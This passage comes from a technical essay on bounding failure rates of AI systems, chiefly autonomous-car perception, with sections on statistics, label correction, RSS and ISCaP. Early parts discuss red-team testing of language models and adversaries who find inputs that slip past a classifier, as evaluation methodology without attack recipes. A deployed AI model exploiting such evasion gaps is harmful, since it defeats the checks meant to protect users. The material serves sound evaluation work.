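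*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to tests that try to get harmful answers from language models. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts has a harm rate below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the test would come out clean only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the test would still come out clean 59% of the time.

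These formulas require independent trials. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second gives 300 images of a bus but only one encounter. If low sun hides the lamps in one frame, it probably hides them in the next. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. In one of Kaur's examples, 1,000 trials in groups of 25, with a correlation of only 0.1, carry about as much information as 290 independent trials. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the grouping for the final bound.

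The unit of counting can also be unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report does not state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The failure rate can therefore be estimated per prompt (0.33–3.09%) but not per response, even though users receive individual responses. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported "0%" may not mean zero failures if the developer does not give the number of trials or explain the rounding.

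### Sampling rare concepts

Random samples contain few examples of a rare concept. If one stopped vehicle in 500 is a school bus with active signals, a random sample of 1,000 stopped vehicles will include about two. Testers can find more by dividing the cases into groups, called strata, and sampling more heavily from the groups where the concept is likely to occur. They then have to weight each group's error rate by its share of all cases:

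overall error rate = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + …

Here W₁ is the first group's share of all cases and r₁ is the error rate in the sample from that group. Suppose a car's logs contain 100,000 stopped vehicles, and the testers divide them by the classifier's score for "school bus with active signals". They check 500 from each group:

| Classifier's score | Share of all cases | Errors in 500 | Error rate | Contribution to overall rate |
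|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | 2% | 50 | 10% | 0.20% |
| Below 0.1 | 98% | 1 | 0.2% | 0.20% |

The overall error rate is about 0.4%. Adding up the errors without weighting them would give 51 in 1,000, or 5.1%, which is about 13 times too high.

Half of the estimate comes from a single error in the low-scoring group. The 95% interval for that group's error rate reaches 1.1%, so the overall rate could be above 1%. The testers should check more low-scoring vehicles next, even though most checks will find no errors. If they had checked only high-scoring vehicles, they would have overlooked the buses that the classifier missed most badly.

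Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a more flexible version that Pinterest uses every day. Posts with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to enter the sample, and a small constant keeps posts with very low scores from being excluded. Each sampled post then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If yᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the chance of selecting case i, the basic estimate is:

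error rate = Σ(yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

Pinterest also multiplies each term by the post's views, to estimate the share of views that go to violating posts. Using risk scores raised the share of violating posts in its samples by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, moderate use of the scores narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. A much stronger preference for high scores made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did, because the few low-scoring posts that entered the sample had enormous weights.

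### Correcting for wrong labels

Pinterest's sampled posts get their labels from a language model, which makes mistakes of its own. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in medical screening. It uses two properties of the labeller. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true cases that the labeller marks, and specificity (Sp) is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves unmarked. If the true share of violating posts is θ, the labeller will mark a share m:

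m = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For example, suppose a labeller with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% marks 5% of posts as hateful. The corrected share of hateful posts is 0.02 / 0.87, or 2.3%, so more than half of the marked posts are false alarms. This happens because almost all posts are harmless. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when one post in 1,000 violates a policy, about half of the marked posts are false alarms even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

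The correction is sensitive to small mistakes in the specificity. If the labeller's specificity were 96% instead of 97%, the corrected share would be 1.2%, and at 98% it would be 3.4%. Testers estimate sensitivity and specificity by comparing the labeller with people on a limited number of cases, so they should include the uncertainty in those estimates in the final interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

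The formula also cannot recover what a labeller never marks. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an automated judge reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula gives zero or a negative number for such a batch, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

Wrong labels cause even more trouble when the system under test is better than its labellers. Suppose a system misreads a yes-or-no concept in 0.5% of 10,000 cases, the reference labels are wrong in 2%, and the two kinds of mistake are independent:

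| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 9,751 | 49 |
| Label wrong | 199 | 1 |

The system disagrees with the labels in 248 cases, so its error rate appears to be 2.5%, five times the true figure. Only 49 of the disagreements are system errors. In the one case where the system and the label are both wrong, they agree, so the test counts the system as right. If the developers eliminated every system error, the measured rate would fall only to 2.0%.

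If r is the labels' error rate and d is the rate at which the system and the labels disagree, the system's error rate is (d − r) / (1 − 2r), which gives the correct 0.5% here. But testers who estimated r at 2.3% would get 0.2%, and those who estimated 1.7% would get 0.8%. The formula also fails if the same conditions mislead the system and the labellers. If all 50 of the system's errors occurred where the labels were also wrong, there would be only 150 disagreements, and the formula would give a negative error rate.

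It is usually better to improve the labels. Reviewers can look at the 248 disagreements again with better evidence, such as video from another camera, without knowing which answer came from the system. They should also check a random sample of the agreements, because checking only the disagreements would miss cases where the system and the label were both wrong.

Better evidence doesn't help if the concept itself is unclear. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving the same instructions to a second group of people who didn't set the reference labels. If these people often disagree with the labels too, some of the model's apparent errors probably come from the task. The paper estimates that share by dividing the people's error rate by the sum of the people's and the model's error rates. If people differ from the labels in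 10% of cases and the model in 20%, this method attributes a third of the model's errors to ambiguity. The estimate is rough because it compares totals without checking whether the people and the model differed from the labels in the same cases.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

If one stopped vehicle in 500 is a school bus with active signals, a classifier that never reports such a bus is 99.8% accurate. Accuracy gives every case equal weight, so it mostly reflects the common, easy cases. It also counts errors that don't affect the verdict.

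A decision-weighted error rate gives each misreading a cost that depends on how it changes the verdict:

weighted error = (1/n) × Σ w(R(c(xᵢ)), R(ĉ(xᵢ)))

The cost w is zero if both verdicts are the same. Suppose two classifiers each judge 10,000 stopped vehicles, and passing a loading bus counts as 50 times as bad as stopping needlessly:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 99.2% |
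| Misreadings | 150 | 80 |
| Misreadings that cause a needless stop | 40 | 10 |
| Misreadings that cause the car to pass a loading bus | 2 | 6 |
| Total cost | 140 | 310 |

Classifier B is more accurate, but its errors do more than twice as much harm. It would be the better choice only if passing a loading bus were less than 7.5 times as bad as a needless stop. Since the result depends on this judgement, developers should report the separate counts as well as the total.

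Weast (2020), of Intel, argued in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that a sensing mistake should count as a failure only if it affects the car's ability to follow its safety rules. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) still found no adequate method for testing perception with safety in mind.

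Newer metrics estimate the consequences of an error from its geometry. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one that penalises a detector for making an object seem smaller or farther away than it is, since the car might then drive too close. The paper compares several metrics with collision rates in simulated driving. Mean average precision, the standard measure of detection quality, had a correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate (ignoring the sign), while a score that combined a standard benchmark with the new metric reached 0.93. This suggests that the combined score is better for choosing between detectors, but a correlation in simulation is not enough to convert a score into a collision rate on real roads.

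In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) express errors in physical units. For an object the software missed, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. For an object that wasn't there, they calculate how much speed the car would lose by braking for it. Between 65% and 93% of the errors in their tests fell below the thresholds they set for critical errors. On one dataset, the system AB3DMOT reported fewer nonexistent cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172). But it would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking, because its false detections lasted longer.

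These metrics do not measure p, because they leave out the driving rule. Kaul and colleagues' check for possible collisions ignores lanes and maps, so it can rate a missed car on the opposite side of the road as critical. On one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the test car's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend their metrics for finding errors worth investigating, not for certifying safety.

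### What conformal prediction guarantees

An audit measures errors after the fact. Conformal prediction is a way for a classifier to express doubt about each new case. Instead of a single value, it gives a set of possible values that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Take n labelled cases that played no part in training the classifier.
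2. For each case, calculate a misfit, such as 1 minus the score that the classifier gave to the correct value.
3. Sort the misfits from smallest to largest. For 99% coverage, use the one in position 0.99 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, include every value whose misfit is no greater than the cut-off.

With 999 labelled cases, the cut-off is the 990th smallest misfit. The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. The new case's misfit is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier will often return a set that contains every possible value.

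For a school bus's signals, the set might contain "active", "inactive" or both. A cautious rule would stop the car whenever the set includes "active". Developers could then limit how often the car misses active signals without relying on the classifier's scores being accurate probabilities.

The guarantee holds only on average over all cases. If 1% of the vehicles are school buses with active signals, the sets could be wrong for every one of those buses and right for everything else, and coverage would still be 99%. Developers can prevent this by calculating a separate cut-off for those buses from at least 99 labelled examples of them. But coverage could still be poor for a smaller group, such as buses seen at dusk.

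Conformal prediction also treats the reference labels as correct, so a prediction set can reliably contain the value labellers would choose and still exclude the true one. It provides no evidence about s.

### Changed conditions, attackers and unforeseen cases

These bounds apply only to cases drawn the same way as the sample. Kaur argues that we can't infer anything about other conditions from a test with no failures without a further assumption, because all of a system's failures might occur in situations that are very rare in the test but common in use. For example, a car that passed every test in summer could fail whenever snow covers the bus's lamps.

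If the car starts driving more at night but its error rates by day and by night stay the same, developers can correct the overall error rate by reweighting the two strata. They cannot do this for snow if the sample included no driving in snow. A new camera, a software update or a different design of bus can change the error rates within each stratum, and then developers need a new sample.

People who want the system to fail cause a different problem, because they don't choose cases at random. Suppose one wording in a million gets a hateful post past a classifier. A random test would almost certainly miss it, but a user who finds it can use it in every post and share it with others. The failure rate on that user's posts would then be 100%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

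Testers can imitate such users by trying to defeat the system themselves. If an expert tries a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last answer, Kaur counts this as one trial, not a hundred. The evidence from a failed attack depends on how likely the attack was to succeed against an unsafe system. In Kaur's illustration, one failure of an attack that works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a harmful answer. Each ordinary prompt provides little evidence because the prompts are meant to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. An attack that works equally well on both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails. Testers therefore need to try their attacks on a model they know is unsafe, which few developers report doing.

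Specification errors are the hardest to bound because they can depend on situations that the people who wrote the rule never considered. If the same people write the test cases, they will probably omit those situations again, and even a thousand correct verdicts on those cases would not limit the error rate elsewhere. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for testing AI evaluators, found no false admissions among 20 components. It reported an upper limit of 13.9% on the false admission rate, but only for the kinds of component in the sample.

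A random sample of real driving can include situations nobody expected. If a panel finds no specification errors in 3,000 encounters, it can bound their combined rate at about 0.1% for that period and place, provided it would have recognised one. But suppose a school district then starts using minibuses without flashing lights. The rule "stop for a school bus with active signals" will let the car drive past while children are boarding. None of the 3,000 encounters involved such a minibus, so the panel cannot use the bound to estimate how often this will happen.

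## Bounding system failure from evidence about components

To show how often a car will fail, a safety case needs more than separate error rates for the car's classifier, planning software and brakes. It also needs an argument that uses those rates to support a claim about the whole car. Some of these arguments are strict logical chains. Others multiply probabilities, and their results can be wrong by a factor of a thousand if errors tend to occur together.

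### Contracts that fit together

Suppose a car has to stop before it reaches a school bus. The contract for its perception software is that, in daylight and dry weather, its estimate of the distance to the bus is never more than 2 metres off. The contract for its controller, the software that operates the brakes, is that the car stops in time if the estimate stays within that limit. Together, the two contracts imply that the car stops in time in daylight and dry weather.

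In general, let A be the assumptions about the surroundings, d the true distance, d̂ the estimated distance and ε the largest error allowed:

1. If A holds, then |d̂ − d| ≤ ε.
2. If |d̂ − d| ≤ ε at all times, the car is safe.
3. Therefore, if A holds, the car is safe.

The controller usually has other assumptions, such as working brakes, which engineers have to add to A. The contracts also have to match. If the controller tolerates errors of only 1.5 metres, the guarantee for the whole system no longer follows, even though both components meet their contracts. Real systems have many more contracts, and tools such as ScenicProver help engineers keep track of them.

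The second step has to cover every possible sequence of errors up to ε. At ten camera frames per second, if the estimated distance to a parked bus goes from 2 metres too short in one frame to 2 metres too long in the next, the bus seems to move away at 40 metres per second. A controller that calculates speed from successive distances might then stop braking, even though each estimate satisfied the contract.

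Engineers can also work backwards from the controller. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes "perception contracts", which set an accuracy for the perception software that is sufficient to prove the whole system safe. Testers can then check whether the software achieves it.

Contracts can depend on each other in a circle. The perception software may be accurate only below 60 km/h, while the controller stays below 60 km/h only if perception reads the speed correctly. Engineers can avoid circular reasoning by arguing forward in time. If both contracts have held up to now, each guarantees that the other holds at the next step, so engineers only need to check that both hold at the start.

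In practice, the weak point of a guarantee is often its assumptions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions behind the formal guarantees in 104 papers on systems such as cars and robots in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* Only 8.5% of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned sensing or perception, compared with 53.8% for the mathematical model of the system. Some papers may have included perception in the model without saying so. But a reader who doesn't know what a proof assumes about the sensors can't check whether the proof applies to a real car.

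### Adding up the chances of a broken link

No real classifier keeps its errors below ε every time, so each link in the chain has some chance of breaking. If the system fails, at least one link must have broken. For any two events E₁ and E₂:

P(E₁ or E₂) = P(E₁) + P(E₂) − P(both) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂)

Applying this repeatedly gives the union bound, which limits the chance of system failure to the sum of the chances that each link breaks. The table shows invented figures for a car that meets stopped school buses:

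| Broken link | Upper limit per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| The conditions fall outside A, for example because of snow | 2 |
| The perception error exceeds ε | 5 |
| The controller or brakes break their contract | 1 |
| System failure | 8 |

The limit of 8 holds regardless of how the links depend on one another. If snow often causes the perception errors too, the sum counts those encounters twice, so the true figure is lower. It may also be lower because an error slightly larger than ε often does no harm.

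The chances that each limit is wrong also add up. If testers establish each of the three limits with 95% confidence, they can be only 85% confident that all three are correct. To be 95% confident in the total, they need about 98.3% confidence in each. For a limit of 2 in 10,000, that means about 20,500 trials without a failure instead of 15,000.

The union bound is less useful when applied to single camera frames. At ten frames per second, a detector processes 36,000 frames an hour. If it misses an object in one frame in a million, the bound allows a system failure about every 28 hours, even though a single missed frame is almost always harmless. A tighter bound requires working out which runs of errors are dangerous, and when.

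### ISCaP and the left turn

Salay and colleagues developed a template for this step, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). Its top claim is that the probability of the car crashing because of a misperception is below a set limit. The template divides that probability among "hazardous misperception patterns", each of which pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of errors that would be dangerous in it.

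In the left-turn example, a car waiting at an intersection might start to turn when an oncoming vehicle is too close. This could happen if the perception software misses the vehicle for several frames or gets its position or speed wrong. The same errors would usually be harmless if the car were parked.

For each pattern, the crash probability is a product of three factors:

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(errors | scenario) × P(crash | scenario and errors)

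Suppose a car makes two left turns an hour in front of oncoming traffic, dangerous errors occur on 1 in 100,000 of those turns, and half of those errors lead to a crash. With these invented figures, the expected rate is 2 × 0.00001 × 0.5, or one crash per 100,000 hours. Developers can estimate each factor separately, using driving records for how often the scenario occurs, tests against reference labels for how often the errors occur, and simulations with deliberately inserted errors for how many lead to crashes. They also have to show that the error pattern they count as dangerous includes every run of errors that could cause a crash in that scenario.

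The hardest step is inferring the error rate for runs of frames from the rate for single frames. In the left-turn example, Salay and colleagues treat position errors caused by rain as independent from one frame to the next. But if the oncoming car's surface reflects badly, the error will recur in every frame. Suppose five wrong frames in a row are enough to cause a bad turn. If each frame has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of five wrong frames in a row is about 3 in 10 million. If 1 car in 1,000 has a surface that causes an error in every frame, the chance is at least 1 in 1,000. Salay and colleagues therefore divide each scenario by conditions that affect perception and allow a different formula for each.

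### A worked bound for a stopped car

Salay and colleagues used real test data to analyze one pattern of failure, in which a car approaches a stopped car and the detector misses it. Their detector was PointPillars, a program that finds objects in lidar data, running at ten frames per second. The tracking software drops the stopped car only after nine misses in a row. In the worst case, another five frames without braking make a crash unavoidable, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. An approach lasts at most 55 frames.

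They tested crowded scenes, with more than 10 objects within 40 metres, separately:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share in which the detector missed it | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on that share (99% interval) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames at the upper limit | 1.15 in 100,000 | 206 in 100,000 |
| Upper limit on share of approaches | 97.3% | 4.3% |
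| Contribution to the bound | 1.1 in 100,000 | 8.9 in 100,000 |

The total bound is about 1 in 10,000 approaches. Almost 90% of it comes from crowded scenes, even though the detector did slightly better in those, because 67 frames are too few for a tight limit. If the developers tested as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and got the same miss rate, the bound would fall below 1.2 in 100,000 without any change to the detector.

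Salay and colleagues report a final bound on crashes of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per tenth of a second. They assume an intersection every 500 metres, with a stopped car at each one. At 40 km/h, a car makes 80 approaches an hour, and the bound allows about one crash every 125 hours. This is an upper limit for a single research detector, and they count every approach with 14 misses as a crash.

Even so, the true rate could be higher, because the calculation treats missed frames as independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector could never recognise 1 in every 1,000 stopped cars, those cars alone would raise the rate to ten times the bound.

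Most of an ISCaP argument can be reused when developers retrain the detector. They need new miss rates, but not new scenarios or a new analysis of how the car brakes. The template also makes gaps visible by reserving part of the total for crashes that no pattern covers. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this share on a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles, leaving 0.6%. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers, which may be wrong.

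The top claim also assumes that all other components work as designed. Developers can relax this assumption, for instance by adding a failure rate for the camera. But a component can work as designed and still be badly designed. For example, the tracking software in Koopman and Widen's robotaxi worked as designed when it ignored the rear half of an articulated bus. The detector had found both halves, so a bound on the detector's errors would not have covered the crash.

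### A driving rule with a proof

ISCaP starts with perception and assumes the rest of the car is sound. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that Mobileye uses for its self-driving technology, does the reverse. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) translates five common-sense rules into mathematics. Under these rules, a car should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where its view is limited, and avoid any accident it can without causing another.

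For the first rule, they calculated the smallest safe distance to the car in front:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time ρ to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at B at most. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third is its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

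Suppose both cars are driving at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and the rear car responds in half a second. It may accelerate at 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and it brakes at 0.6 g. The front car can brake at up to 1 g. The safe distance is:

12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 − 31.9 = 40.5 metres

The proof works forward in time. While the distance is safe, the cars cannot collide. As soon as it becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes, which brings it to a stop or back to a safe distance before it can hit the car in front. The same reasoning then applies from that point. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extended the proof to lane changes, intersections and pedestrians, and showed that no collisions would happen if everyone on the road followed the rules.

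The formula requires correct distances and speeds, so it can serve as the controller's half of a contract. Suppose the perception software may overestimate the distance to the car in front by 2 metres and that car's speed by 1 metre per second. The following car then needs an extra 2 metres for the distance error and 2.5 metres for the speed error, so it should keep the estimated distance to at least 45 metres.

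### Ice, worn brakes and collisions in mid-braking

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined what happens when the other values in the formula are uncertain. For example, the front car may have better tyres than expected, the rear car's brakes may be worn, hot or wet, and either car may hit a patch of ice that the other misses. Intel, which was testing RSS with Mobileye, funded the work and employed one of its authors.

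If the rear car can brake at only 0.05 g because of ice while the front car still brakes at 1 g, the safe distance at 90 km/h grows from 40.5 to 695 metres. A car that always assumed the worst conditions would be useless on a dry summer day, but its safety guarantee would not hold in winter if it always assumed dry roads.

Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original analysis did not cover. The formula compares where the two cars stop, which works if the front car brakes harder. But a rear car with much better brakes could hit the front car while both are still braking, even if its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. If the rear car can brake at 1 g and the front car at only 0.3 g, the original formula gives a safe distance of zero at 90 km/h, while the corrected formula gives 1.4 metres.

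They handle uncertainty by dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as "flat and dry" or "possible ice on a hill". Engineers can then prove a safe distance for each region using its worst case. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified the region it is in. This makes the problem more manageable, but the region becomes another concept that the car can misread. If the car mistakes black ice for wet asphalt, it makes a perception error, and the proof for wet asphalt doesn't protect it.

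### Misses, ghosts and three separate sensors

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe two kinds of sensing error. In a "safety-critical miss", the car classifies a dangerous situation as safe. In a "safety-critical ghost", it classifies a safe situation as dangerous, and it can cause a crash by braking hard at high speed with another car close behind.

Their target is at most one crash caused by such errors in a billion hours of driving. They estimate that human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and argue that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing the target directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, or about 30 billion miles.

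They propose three subsystems that use different technologies and vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The car then misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Suppose each subsystem has a probability of at most p of missing a danger, and the same limit for ghosts. Let c measure how much more often two subsystems fail together than they would by chance, so that c = 1 if they are independent. There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error, so:

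P(miss or ghost) ≤ 6cp²

If c = 1, each subsystem can fail about once in 77,000 hours and the car will still meet the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 100,000 hours of data are enough, instead of a billion. Showing that a subsystem meets this rate with the usual 95% confidence would take about 230,000 hours without a failure, still far less than a billion.

The saving depends on c being small, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for but do not measure. Bad weather impairs cameras but not radar, while metal objects can cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog tends to make cameras miss objects, whereas it may make lidar report objects that are not there. These differences are good reasons to expect some independence, but they do not show that two subsystems will almost never miss the same object.

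### How a shared cause defeats redundancy

The effect of c is easiest to see with two channels, such as a camera and a radar, that each miss a danger once in 10,000 cases (10⁻⁴):

| How the failures are related | Chance that both channels fail |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻⁸ |
| They occur only in fog, which is present 1% of the time, and are independent within it | 10⁻⁶ |
| A shared cause disables both channels once in 100,000 cases | 10⁻⁵ |
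| The channels always fail together | 10⁻⁴ |

In the fog example, each channel fails in 1% of foggy cases, so both fail in 1 in 10,000 foggy cases. Neither channel affects the other, but fog makes both worse at the same time, so the overall rate of double failures is 100 times the product of the channels' overall failure rates.

With a shared cause, joint failures are 1,000 times as common as they would be if the channels failed independently. The cause could be mud that covers both sensors, or an unusual bus missing from both training sets. Improving the channels in other ways would hardly reduce joint failures. Even if the failures specific to each channel fell to one in a million, both channels would still fail together about once in 100,000 cases.

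Testing each channel separately cannot reveal a shared cause of failure, because it measures only how often that channel fails. Developers need recordings of both channels in the same situations. About 300,000 joint trials without a double failure would rule out, with 95% confidence, a shared cause as common as 1 in 100,000. Confirming that the double-failure rate is below 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million such trials. Redundancy can make a car much safer, but most of the reduction in testing comes from assuming that the channels fail independently.

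Mobileye still states on its website that the probability of its system missing a critical object is the product of the probabilities that each of its two subsystems misses it, one using only cameras and the other using lidar and radar. That is correct only if the subsystems fail independently. The company says separate channels increase independence, but gives no measurement of how often both fail together.

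Mobileye also sets separate targets for the two kinds of failure. For perception, it aims for the longest possible mean time between failures, counting only errors that inevitably lead to a crash. It argues such errors are easy to define, because any two people would agree on whether there is a car ahead. Whether to yield at an intersection is a matter of judgement, so Mobileye wants regulators to define what risk is reasonable. For driving decisions, it aims for zero failures, which it says RSS achieves by guaranteeing that the car never causes an accident.

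### From perception errors to hours between crashes

In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), of Intel and Mobileye, estimate the mean time between failures (MTBF) of a whole car. A perception error causes a crash only in certain traffic situations, so they multiply the error rate λₚ by the share of time q that the car spends in such situations. They do this separately for errors that make a situation look safer than it is and for those that make it look more dangerous, and add the results:

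λ = λₚ₁q₁ + λₚ₂q₂, and MTBF = 1/λ

One application of the model covered missed vehicles on German highways, using 150 hours of traffic filmed by drones. Cars spent about 20% of the time in situations where missing the vehicle ahead could cause a crash, such as when that vehicle was slowing down. To have at most one severe crash in a million hours, a car could therefore make no more than one severe perception error in 200,000 hours. Human drivers have a crash with severe or fatal injuries about once in 130,000 hours on these roads.

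The model assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent. This is doubtful, since heavy rain can blind sensors and make other drivers brake. But dependence can raise the crash rate at most fivefold, from 0.2λₚ to λₚ, which would happen if every perception error occurred in a dangerous situation. For two channels that each fail once in 10,000 cases, complete dependence makes double failures 10,000 times as common as they would be under independence. Assuming independence is therefore much riskier when both probabilities are small.

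Oboril and colleagues also tested PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recorded driving, in which it had three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. Counting each frame separately, they calculated a mean time between failures of about 0.4 hours. Counting each miss as a single event would give 2.3 hours, and with so few events the 95% interval would run from about 0.8 to 11 hours. They acknowledge that their model should account for how long errors last, and expect a commercial system with several kinds of sensor to do much better. The example combines error rates from one set of recordings with highway traffic from another, so it illustrates how their model works but doesn't measure the safety of any car.

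### Checking the assumptions in a new place

All these calculations can fail if the car moves to a place where perception works less well. Peper and colleagues combine a proof about the original environment with a test of whether it still applies in a new one. Their method has three steps:

1. **Build a model from data.** They divide the possible states of the system into small tiles. For each tile, they record how often the perception software makes errors of each size and put a confidence interval around each frequency.
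2. **Verify the model.** A program called a model checker finds the lowest probability of safe behaviour that is compatible with all those intervals.
3. **Validate it in the new environment.** They collect new data and calculate the probability that the error frequencies there still fall within the original intervals.

The result is a statement with two probabilities, such as "we are 90% confident that the system is safe at least 99% of the time". The first is the level of confidence in the model, and the second is the probability of safety if the model is right. Wider intervals make the model more likely to fit the new environment but lower the guaranteed probability of safety.

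Peper and colleagues tried the method on two simple simulations. In one, an agent had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. The model checker guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%, and the agent succeeded in every test run in the original environment. Repeated validation in that environment gave 65–78% confidence in the model. In ten environments with large added errors, confidence fell to zero and the agent's success rate dropped to between 2.5% and 50.5%. They left out smaller errors because they could not be sure whether those environments lay outside the model.

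In the other simulation, a program estimated a car's position from noisy images as the car tried to climb a hill. The guaranteed success rate was 99.9%, but only for certain starting conditions, such as when the car was already near the top and moving fast.

Peper and colleagues calculate confidence for each tile and report the median, because tiles with little data would otherwise dominate. Their theorem, however, applies to the lowest confidence of any tile, which is a more cautious figure. With the median, up to half of the tiles could fit the new environment less well than the reported figure suggests, including the tiles where errors are most dangerous. The method also needs a very large model even for these small examples, so it is far from ready for a car in city traffic.

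### The rule at the top

Every bound of this kind depends on the assumption that the top-level rule is correct. In the earlier formula, P(wrong action) ≤ p + s + e, evidence about components can limit perception errors (p) and execution errors (e), but not specification errors (s). Suppose a component argument limits p + e to 8 in 10,000 encounters (0.08%), but an audit like the one described earlier shows that s could be as high as 6%. The overall limit is then about 6.1%, almost all of it from specification errors.

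In ISCaP, the top-level event is a crash. A car that drives past a loading school bus without hitting anyone has not failed by that standard, even though it has broken the law and put children at risk. Developers could replace "crash" with "illegal pass", but only if they knew they needed to.

RSS contains more debatable choices, because it defines when a car is responsible for an accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive at normal speed, and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. That may be reasonable for an adult, but many people would want the car to slow down for a group of small children. The proof guarantees only that the car follows the rule, so Mobileye could meet its target of no driving-policy failures and its cars could still have crashes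 that a more cautious rule would have prevented.

To illustrate how to formalise a safety requirement, Peper and colleagues use the rule that a car must make an emergency stop within five seconds of observing a pedestrian in the road. A car at 40 km/h that brakes evenly to a stop in five seconds travels about 28 metres, so it could hit a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and still satisfy the rule.

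## Component arguments and end-to-end tests compared

A track test would soon expose the flaw in the rule that gives a car five seconds to stop for a pedestrian. The car could obey the rule and still hit a dummy 20 metres ahead, and the testers would see the problem without knowing anything about its software. An end-to-end test can therefore find faults in the assumptions of a compositional argument. But it needs a great many trials to measure a rare failure, and it doesn't use most of what the developers already know about the parts.

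### The case for testing the whole system

An end-to-end test detects a failure regardless of its cause. It can reveal a misread lamp, a missing exception in the rule, or a car that decides to stop but brakes too gently. It can also reveal faults that arise only when several parts work together, such as the one that led to Waymo's school-bus recall.

A test can reveal a specification error only if someone judges the outcome without relying on the rule. Many of these errors will still be missed if the test records only collisions.

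The main drawback of end-to-end tests is the number of trials they require. Showing that a car fails less than once in 10,000 encounters takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. The result also applies only to the version that the developers tested. If they retrain the detector, they may argue that the old results still hold because the rest of the car is the same, but that is an argument about components. A failed test also does not show which part to repair, so someone has to go back to the logs and substitute corrected values to find it.

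### The case for evidence about the parts

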